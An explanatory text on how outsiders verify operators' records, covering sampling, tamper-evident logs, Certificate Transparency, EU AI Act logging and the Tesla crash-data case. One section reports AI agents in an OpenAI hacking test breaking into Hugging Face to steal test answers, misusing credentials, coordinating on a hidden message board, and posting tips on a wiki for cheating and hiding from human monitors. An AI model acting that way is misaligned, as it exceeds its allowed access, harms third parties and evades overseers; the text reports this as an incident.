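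A sample without errors does not mean that every decision was correct. If the error rate is 1 per cent, 59 random cases will all be correct about 55 per cent of the time, yet 1 per cent of 200,000 decisions is 2,000 people. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs 299 cases without an error. At the same confidence, 59 cases without an error rule out only a rate of 5 per cent or more. She also has to fix the sample size in advance, and if one of the 59 is wrong, she cannot replace it and keep sampling until she finds no errors. To allow for one error and still rule out a rate of 5 per cent, she needs to plan on 93 cases from the start.

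The rule depends on how she draws the cases and what she compares them with. A caseworker who reread 59 files like that of the woman from the bakery would have found 59 correct sums. Cases that the operator picks are not a random sample, however many there are. A general sample also provides little information about small groups. If 4 per cent of claimants have irregular pay, a sample of 59 will include only two or three of them, so a benefits agency that suspects problems in that group should sample it separately. Sampling also cannot reveal events that were never entered in the list from which the sample is drawn.

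### When both records come from the operator

Some cross-checks use data that the operator produced but outsiders hold. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied Uber's pay in the UK using data that 258 drivers had obtained from the company through their legal right to request it. The data covered 1.5 million trips from before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and pay from trip to trip. After the change, drivers earned less per hour and spent more time waiting for jobs, while Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

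Each driver could already look up individual trips, but pooling the data let the researchers calculate averages and trends that no driver could see alone. The trip records came from Uber, so if its database had left out a trip or stored a wrong fare, the drivers' copies would have contained the same error. Only something like a passenger's receipt could have exposed it. The study is good evidence about what happened to these 258 drivers, but they were volunteers, not a random sample of all Uber drivers, even though the data covered 1.5 million trips.

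In 2021 an outside researcher found a serious error in a large dataset that Facebook was giving academics on how people interacted with posts and links. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared it with Facebook's own public report on widely viewed content, released that August, and the numbers did not agree. In September, as The New York Times reported, Facebook apologised to the researchers and told them that the dataset had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine from their activity. Some academics had already spent months or years working with the data.

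Facebook had produced both sets of figures, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that either was right. Their disagreement was informative because two different figures for the same quantity cannot both be right. Giglietto still had to rule out that the figures measured different things, and he could not tell from them alone which was wrong. Facebook had to check its own systems to find out.

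### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's agents

For several days in July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated an incident without knowing that the two were connected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack on its systems that AI agents had carried out from beginning to end. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, had replaced the stolen *credentials* (the keys and tokens that let a program log in), and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know which AI model had powered the agents.

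The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running them in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company found this out. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. They connected it with ExploitGym and began shutting the test down, but still saw no link to Hugging Face.

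OpenAI and Hugging Face found a link between their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside storage service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to its own break-in, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation.

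| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Date of the earliest agent action that it later recovered | Agents in a test run code on an outside machine |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of its production systems | Staff do not know that agents from its tests are responsible |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
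| 19 | | Investigates an alert and begins to stop the test |
| 20 | Replies that it has already revoked two of the credentials | Reports the credentials it has found |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |
| 27–28 | Publishes a detailed timeline | Adds details to its announcement |

The revoked credentials would have been weak evidence on their own. Hugging Face had begun a wider replacement of its keys as a precaution, so a credential could have been revoked without having been stolen. The agents had also found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where other attackers could have found them too. The match was stronger because, by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had detected that an attacker had taken these particular credentials. Even so, OpenAI wrote only that this made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The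 server name and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either.

This version of the exchange comes from OpenAI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compiled a similar one in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference. He lists OpenAI's customer query under 16 July instead of 17 July. His entry for that day starts with Hugging Face's disclosure and then mentions the query, so he may have grouped the two. A one-day mismatch is typical, and this one doesn't change the substance of what happened.

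Neither company could have reconstructed the whole intrusion from its own logs. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its servers but not who had started them or what task they had. It learned more by retrieving some of the agents' logs from their base, a machine outside both companies, while it was fighting off the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of the resulting timeline. Hugging Face's analysts recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, though there may have been more. They compared these with the platform's own logs and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

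There was at least one more record, which neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had made. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reported that its routine monitoring had listed the contents and edit histories of two public repositories the agents used.

OpenAI could see which models it had run and on what task, but its logs could not show how Hugging Face's servers had responded internally, or that the unknown attacker in Hugging Face's disclosure was one of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also had evidence that nobody had connected in time. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, traced it to an ExploitGym test and noticed an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems where the agents had been leaving each other messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face credentials on the board.

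OpenAI also estimates, in hindsight, that a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that estimate is right, better internal review could have prevented the intrusion without any comparison with outside records. Without that system, OpenAI's staff made the connection only when they heard from the victim.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but the sentence ended a paragraph about the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had traced the attack by itself. The August report is clearer because it separates the activity behind the alert from the events that led to the break-in, and it includes Hugging Face's reply. In late July, Forlini (2026) had pointed out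 in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the public still did not know when OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

The two companies' early accounts also described "materially different" routes into Hugging Face, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The August report contains elements of both, which suggests that each company first described the part of the attack it could see best.

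Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July. Most of this gap comes from a difference in definition. Hugging Face includes the agents' preparation on the outside machine, and OpenAI's own table of events also lists them running code there on 9 July. The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's production systems came on 11 July. Someone who matched the two accounts by start date alone might have taken them for two different attacks.

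The number of victims also depends on definitions. The outside machine ran on Modal, a cloud company. As Forlini reported, Modal first said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems, and Hugging Face then amended its timeline to state that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised. The agents had got into an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running there. Modal therefore counts as a service where the agents misused an account, but not as a platform they broke into. OpenAI used this distinction in its 28 July update, reporting that the agents had used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four services as part of the incident. It said it had found no other activity as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face.

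By the time Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' conduct from inside OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), the two companies had already established whose agents they were.

### Agent activity that neither company had reported

In late August, outside researchers found more activity by OpenAI's agents that was in neither company's account. Reuters reported that a group including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. The group found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Fortune reported that the agents had used the pages to share tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

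The evidence had been there for months. Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed them and cleaned them up as spam, and from 16 June the agents made some 13,000 edits in about a week. Like Hugging Face in July, the moderator could see that something was wrong but not who was behind it. In both cases, someone had to connect the outside record with OpenAI. Until then, the edits looked like vandalism on a quiet website.

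An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity on the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That is a reasonable way to define the incident, but it means the August report can't be read as a full list of what OpenAI's agents did outside its systems that summer. Working out how often agents escaped requires a list of escapes, which even a thorough report on one escape can't provide.

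Reuters later reported that the agents had used at least ten more sites. One researcher warned that all estimates were incomplete and said, "We have no idea how much is out there." If OpenAI published a list of the sites in its logs, outsiders could match it against the ones they had found and apply the two-list formula. The estimated total would probably be too low, because a wiki with thousands of strange edits is easy to spot both in the logs and on the open web, while a single message on an obscure page could escape both searches.

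## How records are protected against later changes

Matching two lists works only if neither side can edit its list after seeing the other's. The simplest safeguard is to send a copy of each record, as soon as it is made, to someone the operator does not control. If the benefits agency had sent the woman from the bakery a copy of her file entry on the day its software calculated the debt, a caseworker could not later have added "claimant confirmed both payments by phone" and passed the note off as part of the original.

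She could edit her copy too, so if it differed from the agency's, there might be no way to tell which was the original. A *digital signature* shows which version the agency issued. The agency uses a secret key to compute a number from the record, and anyone can check that number against the record with a matching public key. If she changed a word, the check would fail. The agency could still sign a second, backdated version, but she would still have the conflicting version it signed first.

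Full copies are practical for one claimant, but an auditor who wanted the same protection for 200,000 decisions a year would have to store 200,000 confidential files, most of which nobody will ever dispute. The agency can instead keep the files and give the auditor only hashes, which are much smaller.

### Hashes and hash chains

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, the file's *hash*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who stored a file's hash in March can therefore hash the file the agency shows her in September and compare the two hashes to see whether the file has changed.

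A *hash chain* extends this to a sequence of records by storing in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If the agency alters entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 4. The agency can replace the hash stored in entry 4, but this changes entry 4's own hash, so it must also update entry 5 and every later entry. A computer can do that quickly, so the chain protects against the agency only if someone outside holds the latest hash, which is enough to expose a change to any earlier entry. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing the records of AI agents, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

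A chain is awkward for checking a single record. To connect entry 3 with the latest hash, the woman would need every entry after it, which means other people's benefit files.

### A tree of eight decisions

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the agency makes eight decisions in a day and writes a record of each. It hashes the records to get h1 to h8. Then it joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12, and does the same with the other pairs. It pairs and hashes the new hashes in the same way until only one, the *root*, remains.

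```
                       root
               /                  \
           h1234                  h5678
          /     \                /     \
       h12       h34          h56       h78
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The agency publishes the root that evening. A month later, someone changes the debt in record 3 from £410 to £140. This changes h3, and with it h34, h1234 and the root. The other 11 hashes stay the same, but the root no longer matches the published one.

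The tree also lets the woman, whose decision is record 3, check that the published root covers her record. The agency sends her an *inclusion proof*, which consists of h4, h12 and h5678.

1. She hashes her own copy of the record to get h3.
2. She joins h3 and h4 and hashes them to get h34.
3. She joins h12 and h34 and hashes them to get h1234.
4. She joins h1234 and h5678 and hashes them to get the root.

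If her result matches the published root, the tree contained her record exactly as she holds it. She can check this with three hashes, without seeing anyone else's file. If the agency had left her record out, it could not have found three hashes that produce the published root.

Each additional level doubles the number of records and adds one hash to the proof. The proof therefore has three hashes when there are eight (2³) records, and only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, when there are about a million (2²⁰).

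*Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962; Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies a widely used system of such logs. It adds a precaution that the example leaves out. Before hashing, the software puts a zero byte in front of a record and a one byte in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

### Consistency proofs and split views

Suppose the agency published one root after six decisions and another after eight. A *consistency proof* shows that the first six records did not change in between. The first root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The agency supplies those two hashes and h78. An auditor combines h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the old root. She then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with h5678, and checks the result against the new root. Both roots depend on the same h1234 and h56, so the first six records are the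 same in both trees. For about a million records, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

The agency could still keep two trees, showing the woman one that contains her objection and the auditor one that doesn't. Each tree would have its own signed roots, and all the proofs would work within each tree, so neither the woman nor the auditor could detect this *split view* alone. If they compared the roots for the same number of records, they would see that the roots differed and that the agency had signed both.

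The designers of Certificate Transparency became more cautious about trusting logs. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues wrote that Merkle trees avoid the need to trust logs blindly, because people can compare roots. In the later specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling warned that a log can show different views to different users. They concluded that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and left the remedy to other work.

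### Witnesses who sign the same root

Users rarely compare roots. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) notes that they would have to get each other's roots from a source other than the log's server, and that direct contact between users is hard to arrange at scale. The paper instead relies on a *witness*, an independent party that signs a root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed for that log. A witness needs to store only the latest root. Users reject any root without enough witness signatures, which can prevent a split view rather than reveal it afterwards.

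If users require signatures from two of three witnesses, two conflicting roots would need four signatures. At least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If users require k signatures from n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both roots. When users require three signatures from ten witnesses, this number is negative, so two separate groups of honest witnesses could each sign a different root without knowing it. Valsorda notes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that under a three-of-ten rule, the people who inspect the log need signatures from at least eight witnesses. Any group of eight shares at least one witness with any group of three.

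Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, built a public directory of encryption keys to demonstrate the method. He required signatures from two of three witnesses, and collecting them added less than a second. His organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the witnesses, so in principle it could sign two conflicting roots and get a different honest outsider to sign each. Nothing suggests that it has done so, but an operator should not be counted as one of its own witnesses.

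A large number of witnesses can hide their dependence on one team. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices placed with trusted custodians, but acknowledges that a single team, Google's TrustFabric, is behind the network.

### Certificate Transparency and the 1.1.1.1 certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a *certificate* that links its name to an encryption key. A *certificate authority* signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site. If an authority signs a certificate for the wrong applicant, an impostor can pose as the bank. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, which prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency.

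Under this system, authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time. Many browsers reject a certificate unless there is evidence that at least two logs have received it, so an authority gains little by keeping a certificate secret. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

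In September 2025, the logs exposed a series of wrongly issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian authority Fina CA had issued 12 such certificates without permission since February 2024. Someone pointed out a suspicious certificate on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Two days later, Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) publicly reported several of the certificates, three of which were still valid. Fina revoked the last ones on 4 September.

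The evidence had been public for about 18 months. Cloudflare runs logs and sells monitoring to others, yet its own system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The company also had not filtered its alerts well enough to keep up with them, or switched them on for all its domains. Staff misjudged the first two reports that outsiders sent through its vulnerability programme. The company called the discovery lucky, because most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service does not require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs.

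The log entries proved that the certificates existed but did not record why Fina had issued them. Fina said they were for internal tests and that it had destroyed the secret keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys were gone, though it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

### Prototypes for AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these logs to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a Merkle log of agents' actions at the operating-system level. *NovaFabric* seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature and an outside timestamp.

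*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for each batch of events. It publishes each batch's root on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy. Two companies in a dispute can then check the record even if they never agreed on a witness beforehand.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. Using measured computing effort and assumed fees, the researchers projected that publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for undetected changes. If an agent produces one event per second, the first event in a batch of 100 stays unpublished for over a minute and a half.

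The team also tampered with ten entries in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding the Merkle trees caught all ten, but only the published roots exposed a split view. The workloads were synthetic, except for 38 events from real coding tasks that the team used to check the overhead.

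*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines what happens if a computer crashes just after returning a decision. If the software returns the decision before writing the record, the crash can erase the only evidence. Beshane's prototype applies a written rule to each AI request and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached permanent storage. On an Apple M4 Pro computer with four requests running at once, waiting for storage took far more time than any other step.

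| Before returning the decision, the system has | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule, with no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signed a record that a crash could still erase | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Forced the record into permanent storage | 16 ms | about 240 |

At 240 requests per second, the slowest setting could handle about 20 million decisions a day, enough for a benefits agency but probably too few for a popular chatbot. Running more requests at once did not raise the limit, because each record had to wait for the one before it. Beshane, an independent researcher, rebuilt the system because his released code had not reproduced the performance claims in his earlier paper. Neither prototype's measurements come from an organisation making real decisions about people.

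### When an unaltered record is false or incomplete

Even a flawless tamper-evident log would not have prevented the error. The benefits agency's software would still have imported the March wages twice, and the log would have preserved both payments of £920. Years later, the agency could prove that nobody had changed the entries, even though the woman had earned £920 only once.

At the Post Office, a log whose root hashes were held by outsiders would have exposed any later edit or deletion of a branch's transactions. Fujitsu could still have inserted new transactions, because such a log allows additions. Unless each entry showed who had made it, subpostmasters could not have distinguished these from their own. The log also would not have detected errors made when a transaction was first recorded, such as the fault at Dalmellington that recorded one £8,000 transfer four times.

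Witnesses do not catch such errors, because they check how the log grows and do not judge its contents. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people easily mistake a check of the log for a check of its entries. An AI agent that writes its own log can also write something false in it, so the Agent Flight Recorder stores the result of each command and leaves out the agent's interpretation. Even so, Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rely on entries written after an attacker takes over the machine.

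A record can also be true but too thin, like an entry that reads only "debt confirmed". The Agent Flight Recorder keeps eight kinds of information about each action:

- what the agent proposed to do
- which rules the system applied, and with what result
- whether a person approved the action
- what command actually ran
- what changed as a result
- which sources the agent had used
- which version of the software was running
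- which other agent, if any, had requested the action

In a simulated incident, the researchers searched for the safety check on one destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The researchers designed both the incident and the searches, so searches in a real investigation may give less clear results.

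The agency also has to keep the files, not just their hashes. If it loses a file and nobody else has a copy, the root shows that a record existed, but the contents cannot be recovered from it.

### Finding events that the log leaves out

An operator can pass every test of its log by never entering an inconvenient event. Sequence numbers make this somewhat harder. Beshane's prototype numbers its records consecutively and rejects a log with a missing number. If the agency removed decision 4,817, the gap would show, and if it renumbered the later decisions, they would no longer match the receipts people already held. But leaving out an event before it is numbered creates no gap.

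The agency could give the people affected part of the evidence by attaching to each debt notice a signed receipt with the decision's number and hash. The claimant, or a charity acting for her, could later ask for an inclusion proof. If the agency could not produce one, the receipt would show that it had broken its commitment. Certificate Transparency works this way, and browsers enforce it by rejecting certificates that lack a timestamp. A comparable rule for benefits would be that nobody has to repay a debt if the notice lacks a valid receipt.

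Omissions can be discovered even if few recipients check. If the agency leaves 50 decisions out of the log and each recipient has an independent 2 per cent chance of checking, the chance that at least one of the 50 discovers the omission is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The chance is lower if the agency leaves out people who seldom complain, so it would help for a charity to check receipts from those groups.

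Some events produce no receipt, such as a claimant's phone call in February that nobody at the agency logged. Her phone company's records can show that she called the agency and how long the call lasted, but not what she said. A tamper-evident log strengthens this check because the agency cannot add a backdated note of the call undetected after seeing those records.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, another safeguard for AI agents. Every command would pass through a protected part of the computer that can prove which software it is running. An outsider could then check that the recording software was the published version. This would make the recording software harder to bypass, though not impossible.

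### Privacy and the duty to delete

A log that anyone can inspect may reveal more than its designers want. Laurie and colleagues warn that certificate logs disclose website names that would otherwise be hard to find, which can help attackers. Publishing hashes instead of names does not always prevent this. If an entry contained only a claimant's name and the size of a debt, anyone who knew the name could hash it with every amount from £1 to £5,000 and see which result matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the number stays secret.

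Valsorda faced this problem with email addresses, which people need to look up in his directory. He used a *verifiable random function*, a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. Users can ask the server about one address at a time, but they cannot test millions of guesses on their own computers.

Deleting data is harder because removing an entry from a Merkle tree changes the root, so the log would no longer pass the test. Under European data protection law, however, people can sometimes require an organisation to erase data about them, and organisations should not keep personal data longer than they need it. Most solutions therefore keep the personal data outside the tree. The agency could store the file and its random number separately, put only the hash in the log, and later delete both. The remaining hash would keep the tree intact without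 giving anyone a practical way to guess the contents.

The Agent Flight Recorder instead encrypts each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys, and destroying a key is meant to make its event unreadable. But the system derives the individual keys from a batch key, so anyone who still holds the batch key can recreate them. Erasing one event therefore requires destroying or replacing the batch key without losing access to the other events. Anyone with the master secret could also recreate the batch key, which is derived from it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the law, since this depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data, and whether the remaining information still points to a person.

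Even a lawful deletion can destroy evidence that someone needs. If the agency erases the woman's file before she discovers the duplicate payment, she cannot reconstruct it from the hash. The agency could add an entry stating when and why it deleted the file, to help others tell a scheduled deletion from a cover-up. It could also give her a copy of the file and its random number before deleting it. With those and the inclusion proof, she could still show what the agency had recorded in March.

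## How outsiders obtain records, and how they are prevented

An inclusion proof doesn't help the woman from the bakery if the agency won't give her the record it refers to. The law provides several ways to obtain records from an operator, but most people can use only one or two.

### Six routes to a record

| Route | Who can use it | What it yields | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data request (EU and UK) | Anyone, for data about themselves | A copy of the data and, for some automated decisions, an explanation of the logic | One month, or up to three for complex requests |
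| Freedom of information request (UK) | Anyone | Information that a public authority already holds, with exemptions | 20 working days for a first answer, much longer on appeal |
| Court disclosure | The parties to a lawsuit | Relevant documents, data and testimony, some of it from third parties | Usually months or years |
| Inspection | A regulator with the legal power | Files, systems and explanations from staff | Quick once inspectors arrive, but investigations can last years |
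| Mandatory incident report | The regulator that receives it | The operator's own account of a serious event | Days or weeks |
| Researcher access (EU) | Independent researchers | A large platform's public data or, after vetting, non-public data | Weeks for public data, usually months for the rest |

The woman's obvious choice is a personal data request, which is normally free and needs no reason. Her file would show both payments of £920, but not whether the March import had doubled anyone else's wages, because she has no right to see other people's files. A journalist could ask the agency this under freedom of information law, but would probably get a total and no cases to check. A British government department can also refuse if finding the answer would cost more than £600 in staff time.

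Freedom of information law mostly covers public bodies, so it would not help outsiders obtain records from a private insurer. The Uber drivers in the Oxford study partly got around this limit by each requesting their own data and pooling it.

People can obtain more through a lawsuit, but few would start one over £410. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including damaging ones, and question witnesses under oath.

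Regulators can obtain records without a lawsuit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, allows inspectors from the European Commission's AI Office to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms while they work. The office can also order a company to keep data that it might otherwise delete. These powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including a benefits agency's software.

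The public learns less than inspectors do. The AI Office has to publish its decisions, but only their main content, and it must take confidential information into account. An equality body can request AI Act documentation through the national authority if it needs it for its work, but a claimant cannot.

Researchers have their own route under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains its two parts. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform, which researchers may want in bulk. Article 40(4), fully in effect since October 2025, covers non-public data, which researchers request through a national regulator. Under both, researchers must be independent of commercial interests and study "systemic risks", such as the spread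 of disinformation, so someone who only wants to know why a platform closed her account does not qualify.

### What the EU AI Act requires operators to record

Outsiders can obtain only records that someone has made. The EU AI Act requires record-keeping for *high-risk* systems, which include AI that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. It divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer* (such as a benefits agency), who uses it.

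| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months; tell people when the system helps decide about them | Same dates |
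| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | 2 August 2026, in form |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to a person it seriously affects | 2 August 2026, in form |

The 2027 date, originally August 2026, is for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring. The 2028 date, originally August 2027, is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Union postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

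The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Articles 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines a high-risk system is in one of the postponed sections. On a natural reading, neither article covers any system until December 2027.

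If a system is already in use when the duties start, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without the logs the duties require.

The logging rule is loose. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* says a system must be able to record events that help people identify risks, follow the product after its sale and monitor how it works in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A benefits log might satisfy Article 12 without showing which wage entries the software added up.

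Six months is also short. If the agency decided the woman's case in March, it might delete the log in September, whereas Robodebt recipients had to account for earnings from several years before. The Act does require the period to suit the system's purpose, so an agency that can reclaim money after five years would struggle to justify deleting its logs after six months. The duty also applies only to logs under the organisation's control, so it may not cover them when a supplier hosts the software.

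Some of the worst systems might fall outside the Act altogether. The Act covers AI, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt, which divided a yearly income by 26, probably would not count as AI.

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. An explanation would give the woman less information than a copy of the log, and the agency would write it from the same faulty file. But it could still help her find the error. If it listed her earnings as £1,840, she would see at once that the figure was double her pay.

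Incident reports also depend on the provider. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers report to the national market surveillance authority, which can then investigate. The Act as adopted in 2024 generally gives providers 15 days to report after learning of an incident, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread cases. Until they have told the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could hamper a later search for the cause. An outsider would value that last rule most, because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence.

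### Benavides v. Tesla: a deleted file and the traces it left

Crash data in a Florida lawsuit survived an early deletion because a second device held a copy. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on drove through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

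In August 2025, The Washington Post used court records and testimony to reconstruct what happened to the data. Within minutes of the crash, the car packed its camera and sensor data into one file, sent the file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. A police investigator asked Tesla for data and received some, but not this file. When the victims' side asked for the file in the lawsuit, Tesla said it could not find it.

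The Autopilot computer had survived outside Tesla's possession. An independent hacker working with the plaintiffs' experts copied its memory. Deleting the file had removed its entry but had not erased all its contents, so he was able to recover the data, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla. The company then found the file on its servers. At trial, the plaintiffs used the data to show what the car's software had detected before the impact. Tesla denied hiding anything, and its lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy.

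In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict was about the car's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers. It did not include a finding that Tesla had deliberately concealed the data.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In September 2026, the victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that there were defects and that the driver was misled (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla urged the appeal court to throw out the award, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

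If the file had existed only on Tesla's servers, the plaintiffs would have had no independent way to challenge the company's statement that it could not find the file. Another family is closer to that position. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the parents of a 19-year-old who died in a crash accuse Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of underbody impact tests, which cannot be recovered from a wrecked car. This is the family's accusation, not a court finding. The family has asked the court for sanctions that would end the case in its favour, which is about the strongest pressure a judge can apply.

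### Trade secrets as a reason to refuse

An operator may admit that a record exists but call it confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a claim in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian who, because of an automated credit check, could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused to explain properly how it had reached its assessment, citing trade secrecy.

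The court ruled that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a way the customer could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, and might not be necessary. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

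This prevents the operator from being the only one assessing its own claim, but the customer must still rely on an official who may not know what to look for. The woman from the bakery would immediately spot a duplicate wage, while a judge reading her file in private might see nothing odd about two payments of £920.

### X: access that almost no researcher got

Platforms can also use contract terms to stop outsiders from collecting information themselves. The social network X banned *scraping*, the automated copying of web pages, in its terms of service. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraped posts in its research. A US judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech. X appealed. A small group can face large legal fees even when the claim against it is weak.

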